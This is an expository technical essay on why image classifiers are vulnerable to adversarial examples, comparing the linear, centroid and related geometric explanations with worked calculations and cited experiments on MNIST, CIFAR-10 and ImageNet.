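# Linear, centroid and feature-scaling explanations of adversarial examples

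## Adversarial examples and the geometry needed to explain them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning classifier gets it wrong. The best-studied cases are pictures. An image classifier, nowadays usually a deep neural network, assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, and a good one rarely errs on ordinary photographs. Yet for almost any photograph, an attacker can compute a change, called a perturbation, that is too faint for a person to notice but makes the same network output a wrong class. Researchers have known how to find perturbations for more than a decade, but they still disagree about why they exist.

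Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They used a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, choosing the direction for each value to increase the network's error. The two pictures look the same to the eye, but GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3%. The perturbation alone looks like coloured static, with nothing resembling a gibbon, and GoogLeNet labelled it "nematode" with 8.2% confidence.

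Two groups independently discovered adversarial examples in 2013. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign a picture to a chosen class, and got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to label a series of photographs "ostrich". The average change per pixel value was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an image file. Biggio, Corona and colleagues reported the other discovery in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, posted online in 2017). One of their targets was a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, trained to tell a handwritten "3" from a "7". It classified an altered "3" as a "7", although the change was visible and the altered image only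 weakly resembled a "7".

Adversarial examples have a longer history than these two papers suggest. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace it to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues tricked linear spam filters by changing a few well-chosen words in an email. An explanation that relies on a property specific to deep networks can't account for that result.

### Points, distances and boundaries

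A digital picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each colour at each pixel. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark with ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three colours, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528. If every number is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a picture x is a point in an n-dimensional cube, where n is the length of the list. A perturbation δ is an arrow starting at x, and the adversarial example is the point x + δ at its tip.

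How long is the arrow? Two measures are in common use:

- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The L-infinity and Euclidean norms can give very different impressions of the same perturbation. Attacks on CIFAR-10 are usually limited to an L-infinity norm of 8/255, or about 0.031. If an attack changes all 3,072 coordinates by the full amount, its Euclidean length is √3072 × 0.031, or about 1.7, more than fifty times the change at any single coordinate. That is still short compared with the typical distance between two random points in the CIFAR-10 cube. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the expected squared distance as 512, which corresponds to a distance of about 23. What matters is whether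 a person would give the altered picture its old label, and either norm is a fair proxy for this only while the limit is small.

A network computes a score, called a logit, for each class. It then converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Because of the exponential, small changes in the logits can change the probabilities a lot. If one class's logit is 5 higher than another's, that class is about 150 times as probable. Let g(x) be the logit of the correct class minus the logit of some rival class. Then g is positive where the correct class has the higher logit and negative where the rival does, and the points where g(x) = 0 form the decision boundary between them. In an n-dimensional space, this boundary has n − 1 dimensions, like a two-dimensional sheet of paper in a three-dimensional room.

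The input gradient ∇g(x) is the list of slopes of g, one for each coordinate of the picture, and it points in the direction in which g rises fastest. For a short enough perturbation,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ,

where the dot product multiplies each coordinate's change by its slope and adds up the products. If this approximation held all the way to the boundary, the boundary would lie at a Euclidean distance of g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂. A picture can therefore be close to the boundary because its lead is small or because the gradient is steep. Networks classify many pictures with a comfortable lead and perturbations of those pictures are tiny too, which points to steep gradients. Much of the quarrel between the explanations is about why the gradients are steep and which way they point.

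The gradient also tells an attacker what to do. Under an L2 limit the best short move runs straight against ∇g. Under an L-infinity limit the best move changes every coordinate by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of its slope; the panda attack did exactly this in one step, and its name is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A single step can miss when the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard stronger attack, therefore works in small steps:

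1. Compute the gradient at the current picture and take a small step that lowers g.
2. If the step has led outside the size limit, or outside the range of valid pixel values, move back to the nearest permitted point. This is the projection.
3. Repeat from the new picture until the attack stops making progress or reaches a fixed number of steps.

The algorithm that Biggio and colleagues used has this shape already.

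### Class averages and the surface of natural images

The class centroid is the average of all the pictures in a class, coordinate by coordinate. It may not look like any of them; the average of a thousand cat pictures, for example, is a blur. A nearest-centroid classifier assigns each input to the class with the closest centroid. Its boundary between two classes is flat and crosses the line joining their centroids at the midpoint, at a right angle. Averaging the activations that a class's pictures produce in an inner layer of a network gives a centroid in the network's representation instead of in pixel space.

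The other notion is the image manifold. Almost every point in the cube looks like static. Researchers commonly assume that natural pictures lie on or near a curved surface, the manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the cube. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, approximate it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to k numbers and then rebuilds it, where k can be ten to a hundred times smaller than n. Salvatore and colleagues get lower figures for single classes of CIFAR-10, about 10 dimensions when they count the directions in which the pictures vary substantially and about 20 when they estimate the dimension from the distances between neighbouring pictures. These numbers measure different things, so it is better to treat the manifold as a useful idealisation than as an object with a known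 number of dimensions.

At any image on the manifold, a perturbation δ splits into an on-manifold part, which runs along the surface, and an off-manifold part perpendicular to it. By the Pythagorean theorem, their squared lengths add up to ‖δ‖₂². Moving along the manifold gives another natural-looking image, while moving off it gives an image that a camera would not produce.

The experiment on the digits already showed this difference. Biggio and colleagues noticed that descent on g alone may end in regions without data, where training barely constrains the classifier. They added a term to the attack that rewards points in regions dense with genuine examples of the target class. With this term, the altered "3" became a recognisable mixture of "3" and "7", but g fell more slowly than in the attack that did not favour resemblance to a "7".

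### What an explanation has to account for

Five findings constrain any theory of adversarial examples:

- The perturbations are tiny, often below what a person can see.
- They look like featureless noise and not like the class that the network wrongly reports.
- They do far more damage than random noise of the same size: in one of the experiments of Szegedy and colleagues on handwritten digits, perturbations brought the error of three small networks to 100%, while Gaussian noise of matching strength left it between 2.2% and 2.6%, hardly above the 2% or so on clean digits.
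- They transfer, which means that a perturbation made for one network often fools another, even one that learned from different pictures.
- They can teach, since a fresh network that learns only from adversarial examples under their wrong labels goes on to classify many ordinary pictures correctly, as Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019.

One would expect the first three if a classifier had a few very sensitive directions that random perturbations almost never hit. The last two are harder to explain, because they imply that the sensitive directions are related to the data and are not just accidents of one training run.

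### Where things stand in 2025 and 2026

Defences have improved slowly. They are usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may use any perturbation within a set limit. Researchers can't try every perturbation, so they run strong attacks and report the accuracy under those attacks, which is an upper bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses a set of four attacks called AutoAttack. In a copy of its CIFAR-10 table from late 2020, an ordinary network classified 94.78% of clean pictures correctly and 0.00% under attack at the 8/255 limit, while the best defended network reached 65.87% under attack. The leaderboard's entries run to 2024, and the strongest one that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found has a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It classifies 93.6% of clean pictures correctly, compared with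 99.5% for the best undefended classifier. Nearly all of this progress comes from adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples with their correct labels.

The results on ImageNet are similar. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, examined four of the most robust classifiers. The best scored 79.7% on clean images and 62.3% under AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to half the size allowed on CIFAR-10. They also generated images on which pairs of these classifiers disagreed sharply, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. The people mostly agreed with one another, but each classifier matched their choices about half the time on the images made to set it against another, which is the rate expected by chance. Robustness to small perturbations evidently does not make a classifier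 categorize images as people do.

New explanations of adversarial examples keep appearing, which suggests that no earlier one has been generally accepted. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, state that "there remains no consensus on their fundamental cause". They propose that networks pack more features into a layer than it has dimensions, and that attacks exploit the resulting interference. Salvatore and colleagues still wrote of "mysterious origins" in March 2026. They found that the inputs an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a single class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, so hardly any picture is far from any class. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the number of input dimensions, based on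 experiments with image sets built to isolate the effect of resolution.

Five competing accounts use the geometry above to explain adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues hold that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs, so thousands of tiny changes that each push a score the same way add up to a large change in the score. In the centroid account, which Shamir and colleagues trace to a 2017 lecture by Ian Goodfellow, an attack moves the image toward the average of another class. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin argued in 2016 that a trained classifier's boundary tilts away from the one midway between the centroids, and therefore lies close to the data. Shamir and colleagues propose that the boundary stays close to the image manifold, with only shallow dimples around the training images, so the shortest path across the boundary leads off the manifold. In Yannic Kilcher's feature-scaling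 account, which is related to the "non-robust features" of Ilyas and colleagues, the attack changes features that predict the class but whose values differ over only very small distances in input space.

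## The linear explanation: many tiny changes add up

Researchers first suspected that deep networks were too complicated. Such networks can compute highly nonlinear functions, whose slopes change sharply from point to point, and Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered among ordinary pictures. They compared these examples to the rational numbers, because a random test almost never hits one, yet they are so dense that one lies next to practically every test picture. Others suspected overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training pictures. If so, averaging several networks or penalising complexity (regularization) should help.

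Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe a classifier that would behave like this. It has to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and it is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so the classifier gets a perfect test score, even though rational numbers lie arbitrarily close to every test number. The analogy is coherent, but it doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule.

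Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. They began with a model that has no hidden layers.

### The arithmetic of a linear score

A linear classifier gives a picture x the score w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where w is a list of fixed weights, and chooses a class according to whether the score is above or below a threshold. Adding a perturbation δ changes the score to

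w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ,

so the entire effect of the attack is w · δ. Suppose that the attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε. The term wᵢδᵢ can then be no larger than ε|wᵢ|, and it reaches that value when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The attacker can do this for every coordinate at once, so the best perturbation and its effect are

δ = ε · sign(w) and w · δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

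The sum of the absolute values of the weights is the L1 norm of w, written ‖w‖₁. If w has n coordinates with average absolute value m, this norm is mn and the score shifts by εmn. If m stays the same as coordinates are added, the shift grows in proportion to n, while the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues chose the L-infinity norm because of how cameras and files store pictures. An 8-bit file discards any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white, so a classifier should give the same answer when every change is smaller than that. A linear classifier can't do this if the number of input dimensions, n, is large enough. It responds only to the part of the input that lines up with its weights, even if everything else in the picture is far stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues called this effect "accidental steganography", after the practice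 of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking picture.

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 input values. With ε = 1/255, the score shifts by 150,528/255 × m, or about 590m. If the average weight m is only 0.01, the shift is about 5.9. If the score is the difference between two logits, this multiplies the odds between the two classes by more than 350.

If a coin toss decides the sign of each change instead, each term is +ε|wᵢ| or −ε|wᵢ| with equal probability, so the terms mostly cancel. The sum is zero on average, and because the variances of independent terms add up, its typical size is ε‖w‖₂. If all the weights have the same size m, this equals εm√n. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so the typical shift is about 1.5m, or 0.015 with weights of 0.01. The attack therefore moves the score about 388 times as far with changes of the same size. The factor is smaller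 if the weights are unequal, about 310 if they follow a bell curve. For random signs to match the attack, each pixel value would have to change by about 1.5 times the full range from black to white.

The factor depends on the size of the picture. It is 55 for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 numbers and 28 for a greyscale digit with 784.

### From a linear model to a network

A deep network is not a linear function, but an attacker can treat it as one over a short distance. Training minimises a loss J(θ, x, y), a number that measures how badly a network with weights θ does on a picture x whose correct label is y. As with the difference between two logits, a short perturbation changes the loss by about ∇ₓJ · δ, where ∇ₓJ is the input gradient of the loss. This has the same form as w · δ, with the gradient in place of the weights. The same reasoning therefore gives the perturbation

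δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

which raises the approximate loss by ε‖∇ₓJ‖₁. This is FGSM, the method behind the panda attack. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes slopes during training, also supplies this gradient, so the attack is cheap. Szegedy and colleagues had needed a costly numerical optimization for each picture.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability with an S-shaped curve. For a deep network, its accuracy depends on how close the network is to linear over the length of the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues expected the linear approximation to be good because engineers choose the parts of a network partly for their linearity. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Both are made of linear pieces, which makes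 networks easier to train. Practitioners also try to keep curved units, such as sigmoids, mostly in their nearly straight middle range. If this linearity is what makes networks vulnerable, then design choices that make them easier to train also make them easier to attack.

### Why larger random noise usually fails

The comparison with coin tosses has a geometric counterpart. If a score is linear, its decision boundary is flat, and random noise crosses a flat boundary only if enough of it points straight at the boundary. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen in advance. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, turn this into a bound. Let a picture lie at a distance d from a flat boundary, and draw noise uniformly from a ball of radius r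 around it, where r is at least d. The probability that the noise crosses the boundary is at most

½(1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

For CIFAR-10 pictures and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary, this comes to about one in ten million.

They also measured the effect in trained networks. They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, trained a small convolutional network on each, and found a successful attack for about 90% of the test pictures. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each of these vulnerable pictures. When the perturbations could be up to twice as long as the smallest attack they had found, at least one succeeded on only 0.17% of the pictures. The share was 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times. For two standard ImageNet networks, random perturbations of up to ten times the length succeeded on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the vulnerable pictures.

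These numbers fit the bound only in part. A flat boundary explains why noise is so much weaker than an attack. As expected, noise also works far less well on the ImageNet networks, which have 150,528 input dimensions, though those networks differ in other ways too. But the 40.57% success rate is much too high for a flat boundary at the measured distance. If each try had a one in ten million chance, 2,000 tries should succeed on about one picture in 5,000. Either the attacks often missed the nearest point of the boundary, or the boundary bends toward the pictures in places.

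### The attacks of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested their explanation by running FGSM on several classifiers. Most of the tests used MNIST, the standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits.

| Classifier | Pictures | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | MNIST, 3 against 7 | 0.25 | 99% | – |
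| Shallow softmax model | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Radial-basis-function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

A shallow softmax model extends logistic regression to more than two classes. The logistic regression misclassified only 1.6% of clean digits. A change of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from white to black, but nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the altered digits easily. The CIFAR-10 pictures had been rescaled to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so a change of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

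These classifiers are tiny by today's standards, and PGD has long since replaced FGSM as the usual test of robustness, so the error rates are mainly of historical interest. They were evidence against the older view that extreme nonlinearity causes adversarial examples. Logistic regression and the shallow softmax model have no hidden layers, so extreme nonlinearity can't explain their errors. A single step based on a linear approximation also made the deeper networks misclassify inputs, which would be surprising if their scores changed erratically from one point to the next.

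Goodfellow and colleagues also tried averaging the outputs of twelve maxout networks trained from different random starting points, but an attack on the combination still caused an error rate of 91.1%. Training a model to represent the digits themselves as well as their labels didn't help either. One such generative model had an error rate of 0.88% on clean images and 97.5% under attack.

Adding random noise during training gave almost no protection, as the coin-toss calculation would suggest. The ordinary maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples. A network trained on pictures with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel misclassified 86.2%, and one trained with noise spread evenly between −ε and +ε misclassified 90.4%. The average dot product between such noise and any fixed direction is zero, so the noise rarely contains the combinations of changes that an attacker would choose.

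### The exception: a network that responds to distance

Each unit in a radial-basis-function (RBF) network compares the input with a stored template instead of adding up weighted pixels. Its response falls off rapidly as the input moves away from the template in any direction, whereas a linear score keeps rising as long as the input moves in the direction of the weights.

The RBF network still got 55.4% of the attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. Goodfellow and colleagues counted this as a kind of immunity, because a model that doesn't recognise an input ought to lower its confidence. They read it as support for their explanation, because the confident mistakes went away when they replaced the linear response with a local one.

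The same pattern appeared with random noise, which contains no digit. Giving any digit a probability above 50% counted as an error. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the noise images and the shallow softmax model on 59.8%, while the RBF network never did. Linear scores become more extreme further from the data, so one would expect the first two models to be overconfident on noise.

The RBF result is weaker evidence than it appears. A model with a 55.4% error rate is not robust in the ordinary sense. FGSM also relies on a linear approximation, so it may be a poor attack on a strongly curved model, and part of the drop from 99.9% to 55.4% may be due to the attack rather than the model. A deep network that was both strongly nonlinear and accurate would have been the decisive test. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build one with quadratic units, but every version with enough curvature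 to resist attack had a high error rate even on its training images.

### Does the clean score grow as well?

Tanay and Griffin objected that a shift that grows with n does not imply that more dimensions make a classifier more vulnerable. The shift matters only relative to the score it has to overcome. The clean score w · x is also a sum of n terms, so it grows with n too if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as the picture gets larger. The ratio of the shift to the score then stays the same.

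Tanay and Griffin checked this on the task of telling a 3 from a 7. They enlarged the digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation, which multiplied the number of dimensions by 51, and added a little noise to both the small and large digits. On each set they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for a linear boundary with a wide margin on both sides. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the digits took perturbations with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. The root-mean-square change per pixel was therefore 0.16 in the small digits and 0.155 in the large ones, so the extra dimensions made practically no difference to the change needed per pixel.

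Their second experiment used a made-up problem on which a linear classifier resists attack altogether. Each picture is 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 pictures of each class separates them perfectly. Its weights are near zero on the left half and nearly equal on the right.

The εmn formula applies here too, but it doesn't lead to adversarial examples. Suppose each of the 5,000 weights on the right equals 1. A black half then scores 0 and a white half scores 5,000, with the boundary at 2,500. The attacker can shift the score by 5,000ε, so reaching the boundary takes an ε of 0.5. That turns the black half mid-grey, and a person would also place the picture between the two classes. At an ε of 1, the half is white and the picture really does belong to the other class. Linearity in a high-dimensional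 space is therefore not sufficient for adversarial examples. The score must also depend on something other than the obvious difference between the classes.

Tanay and Griffin's third objection is to the evidence from MNIST. The attack on logistic regression visibly alters the digits, changing each pixel by 0.25, or about 64 steps of an 8-bit file, whereas the panda attack changed each pixel by roughly one step. The MNIST perturbation also has a recognisable shape, similar to the average 3 minus the average 7, while the panda perturbation looks like static. They concluded that fooling a linear model on digits is different from fooling a deep network on photographs, and less puzzling. This seems right about the digits, and it means that the success of FGSM on a small linear model is poor evidence about deep networks. It doesn't show that deep networks fail for some other reason.

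### A corrected dimension argument

The best reply starts by correcting the original formula. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out that the average weight m doesn't stay constant as n grows. Engineers start training from random weights with a variance of about 1/n, so that the signal neither explodes nor dies out from layer to layer. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√n. For a single unit connected to every pixel, the attack shifts the output by about

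ε × n × 1/√n = ε√n.

Vulnerability should therefore grow with the square root of the dimension and not with the dimension itself.

With random weights, some of the products wᵢxᵢ in the clean score are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel and their sum stays roughly the same size as n grows. The attacker chooses the sign of every change so that nothing cancels, and the ratio of the shift to the clean score therefore grows with √n. Tanay and Griffin's constant ratio requires the products in the clean score to mostly have the same sign, as they do in the half-black and half-white pictures. Which ratio applies to a trained classifier depends on how closely its weights line up with the differences between its classes.

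Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √n growth holds at the start of training for a wide range of ReLU networks, including fully connected and convolutional ones. They obtained the same growth for L2 attacks by increasing the permitted L2 norm with √n, which keeps the typical change per pixel constant. Their proof doesn't cover residual networks, whose shortcut connections carry a signal past some of the layers.

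The effect persisted after standard training in an experiment on CIFAR-10. Similar convolutional networks were trained on pictures of 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side, with the larger sizes made by copying pixels. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the L1 norm of the loss gradient grew in proportion to √n, which made the larger pictures easier to attack. Adversarial training with PGD reduced this growth, and strong enough adversarial training removed it.

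Copying pixels adds no information, so this growth can't come from the pictures. If each pixel becomes 64 copies, a linear classifier can give each copy 1/64 of the old weight. The score and the L1 norm of the weights then stay the same, so an attack needs the same ε as before. Tanay and Griffin's SVM found roughly this solution because its training penalises large weights, and the penalty is lowest when the copies share the weight equally. Without a penalty, a linear model keeps some of its random starting weights. The copies of a pixel always have the same value in training, so nothing in the data removes the differences between their weights. An attacker can change the copies separately and exploit all those differences.

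Something similar may happen in deep networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, gradient norms shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and that the gap widened with √n. They suggest that away from the training images, a network tends to revert to the kind of gradients it had before training.

Galloway, Golubeva, Tanay and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, dispute that the link between vulnerability and input dimension is inherent. Batch normalization is a common training aid that rescales each unit's activity using its mean and spread over a small batch of pictures. They argue that it confounded the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, and made an analysis of untrained networks appear to hold after training. When they removed batch normalization and penalised large weights instead, the link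 disappeared.

This result is more consistent with the earlier experiments than it may seem from the dispute, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had also eliminated the growth, using a different form of regularization. Both groups' results imply that larger inputs can make a model easier to attack, and that how much easier depends on the training method.

Dimension dependence is also only part of the problem. Galloway and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images at their original size, with and without batch normalization. PGD changes of at most 0.03 standard deviations per coordinate reduced accuracy from 88.7% to 35.7% with batch normalization, and from 87.9% to 52.9% without it.

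## The centroid explanation: attacks move an input toward another class's average

If a network responds almost linearly, an attacker can shift its scores a long way with many tiny changes to a picture. Linearity alone doesn't determine the direction of those changes, because a linear score can have any weights. According to the centroid explanation, the changes move the picture toward the average of another class.

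According to Shamir and colleagues, people usually imagine that attacks move an image towards "some kind of centroid of the nearest training images with the opposite label", a picture they think is misleading. They credit the idea to Goodfellow's *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (2017), a lecture at Stanford University, and point to 1:11:54 in the recording. They don't quote him, so his claim may have been more cautious. They also say that people usually picture the decision boundary roughly where a nearest-centroid classifier would put it.

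The claim can mean at least three things:

- The perturbation points from the centroid of the picture's own class to the centroid of another.
- The perturbation has some component in that direction, although most of it may point elsewhere.
- The network's internal representation of the picture moves to the centre of another class, whatever the perturbation looks like in pixel space.

### A classifier for which the claim is exact

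Let A and B be two classes with centroids μ_A and μ_B, a distance D apart. A nearest-centroid classifier compares the squared distances from a picture x to the two centroids, so its score for A over B is

g(x) = ‖x − μ_B‖² − ‖x − μ_A‖².

Both squares contain ‖x‖², which cancels and leaves

g(x) = 2(μ_A − μ_B) · x + ‖μ_B‖² − ‖μ_A‖².

This is a linear score with weights 2(μ_A − μ_B). Its gradient is the same everywhere and points from B's centroid to A's, so the shortest attack on a picture of class A, measured in the L2 norm, moves it in the opposite direction. The attack's length is g(x) divided by the gradient's length, 2D. At A's centroid the score is D², so the attack has length D/2, half the distance between the centroids. Pictures in the class vary in their distance from the boundary, but the average is D/2 if distances for misclassified pictures count as negative.

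The attack moves the input parallel to the line between the centroids, rather than straight toward μ_B. A picture of an unusual cat keeps everything that makes it unusual, and only its position along that direction changes.

Under an L-infinity limit, the best attack moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of μ_B − μ_A in that coordinate. FGSM moves the input this way, so even here it wouldn't point exactly at the other average. If the coordinates of μ_B − μ_A follow a bell curve, the attack is about 37° away from the line between the centroids.

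Tanay and Griffin's half-black and half-white pictures are very close to this case, because the attack moves them along the line between the two class averages. The centroid claim holds there, but nobody would call the result an adversarial example.

### Two Gaussian classes

A nearest-centroid classifier is sometimes the best classifier possible. Suppose that A and B are equally common, and that the pictures in each class scatter around their centroid in a spherical Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread σ in every direction. The density of class A at x is then proportional to exp(−‖x − μ_A‖²/2σ²), and likewise for B. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is

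(‖x − μ_B‖² − ‖x − μ_A‖²) / 2σ² = g(x) / 2σ².

The class with the nearer centroid is therefore always more probable, and no classifier can have a lower error rate than one that chooses it. Because the log-odds are exactly linear in x, the weights of logistic regression approach those of this nearest-centroid classifier as the training set grows. The linear and centroid explanations then describe the same attack, in which many tiny changes add up along the line between the two averages.

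The Gaussian case also shows that a boundary can be much closer to a picture than any picture on the other side. This weakens an objection from Shamir and colleagues, who point out that the nearest training images with the opposite label "are all very far away", whereas adversarial perturbations are tiny. For an error rate of 1%, half the gap between the centroids has to be 2.33σ, so the average attack is about 2.33σ long. With 3,072 coordinates, as in CIFAR-10, a typical picture lies about 55σ from its own centroid and about 78σ from a picture of the other class, which is more than thirty times the length of the average attack.

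In the Gaussian case, a classifier is right to change its answer from A to B at the boundary, because the two classes are equally probable there and B is more probable beyond it. But people looking at an attacked photograph have no such doubt about its class. Either photographs are not distributed as in the Gaussian case, or networks don't classify them optimally.

### How long the attack should be

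Half the gap between the centroids limits the attacks on other linear classifiers too. Take any linear classifier with weights w, and average the distance to its boundary over both classes, giving each class equal weight and again counting misclassified pictures as negative. The threshold cancels, and the average is

w · (μ_A − μ_B) / (2‖w‖₂) = ½ D cos θ,

where θ is the deviation angle, the angle between w and the line joining the centroids. The average is largest when θ is zero, which is the nearest-centroid classifier. If attacks on a linear classifier are on average much shorter than D/2, its boundary cannot be the one midway between the centroids.

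By the same formula, the weaker claim that a perturbation has some component toward the other centroid is nearly trivial for linear classifiers. If class A has a higher average score than class B, as it does for every useful linear classifier, then w · (μ_A − μ_B) is positive, and moving a picture against w must also move it in the direction from A's centroid to B's.

For a deep network, the weaker claim is a real prediction because the gradient differs from picture to picture. But half of all random perturbations have a positive component along any given direction, and in 3,072 dimensions the cosine of the angle is typically about 0.018, positive or negative. A measured cosine would have to be well above 0.018 to count as evidence.

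Handwritten digits fit the stronger claim fairly well. Tanay and Griffin noticed that the attack on logistic regression resembles the average 3 minus the average 7. The attack is also large, since changing each of 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an L2 norm of 7. It could therefore cross half the gap between two centroids that are up to 14 apart. The limit is slightly less than 14 because the attack does not point exactly along the line between the centroids.

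Photographs are harder to reconcile with the centroid explanation. Suppose the averages of two classes differ by the same amount at every coordinate. An L-infinity attack on a picture at one centroid then has to change each coordinate by half that amount to reach a boundary midway between them. The usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 would be enough if the averages differed by 16 of the 255 brightness steps. The panda perturbation, at 0.007, would be enough only if they differed by less than four steps. Two blurred averages may well be that similar, so a small perturbation doesn't by itself rule out a boundary midway between the centroids.

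The centroid explanation has greater difficulty accounting for a network's accuracy. If the averages differ by 16 steps and only 1% of pictures fall on the wrong side, the Gaussian calculation limits the spread along the line between the averages to about 3.4 steps per coordinate. If the averages differed mainly in overall brightness, for example, the photographs in a class would have to match in brightness to within a few steps, but photographs taken in different light vary more than that. A network that classifies photographs accurately must therefore use more than the distance to two average pictures.

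### Classes with several centres

The Gaussian model gives each class a single centre, but photographs of one class usually form several groups, such as cats seen from the front and cats curled up asleep. The class average may then be far from every member of the class, and it may be much closer to another class's average than any two groups are to each other.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) and *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) analyse an artificial problem of this kind theoretically. Each input has d coordinates and belongs to one of k clusters. The cluster centres have length √d and are at right angles to one another, exactly in the second paper and nearly in the first. An input is its cluster's centre plus Gaussian noise. Some clusters are labelled +1 and the others −1. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and is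 trained using only these labels, not the cluster identities.

The centres are about √(2d) apart, which is far enough to allow a robust classifier. Frei and colleagues construct one with a hidden unit for each cluster. A negative offset keeps each unit inactive unless the input comes from its own cluster, so an attacker starting from a given input has only one active unit to exploit. With high probability, a perturbation must be longer than √d/8 to change the classification.

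Training doesn't find this network. Frei and colleagues analyse gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. They prove that once the training loss is low enough, the network converges to a solution that classifies nearly all new inputs correctly, but one fixed perturbation, added or subtracted according to the label, changes its answer on nearly all of them. This perturbation points along the sum of the +1 centres minus the sum of the −1 centres, and its length is of order √(d/k) if each label covers at least a fixed share of the clusters. The trained network therefore becomes less robust as the number of clusters k grows, and adding hidden units doesn't help, even though a network that tolerates perturbations of length √d/8 exists for any k.

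A linear classifier shows where √(d/k) comes from. Let its weights be the sum of the +1 centres minus the sum of the −1 centres, all divided by d. An input at the centre of a +1 cluster scores 1, because the other centres are at right angles to it and contribute nothing. But all k centres contribute to the gradient, so an attacker can push in all k directions at once. The gradient has length √(k/d), so the distance to the boundary is 1 divided by this, or √(d/k).

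This attack matches the centroid claim exactly. Suppose each label covers half the clusters. A class centroid is then the average of k/2 perpendicular vectors of length √d, so its length is √(2d/k), and the two class centroids are 2√(d/k) apart. The attack is half that long, √(d/k), and parallel to the line between the centroids. With 3,072 coordinates and ten clusters, the cluster centres are 78 apart but the class centroids are only 35 apart, so the attack's length is about 17.5.

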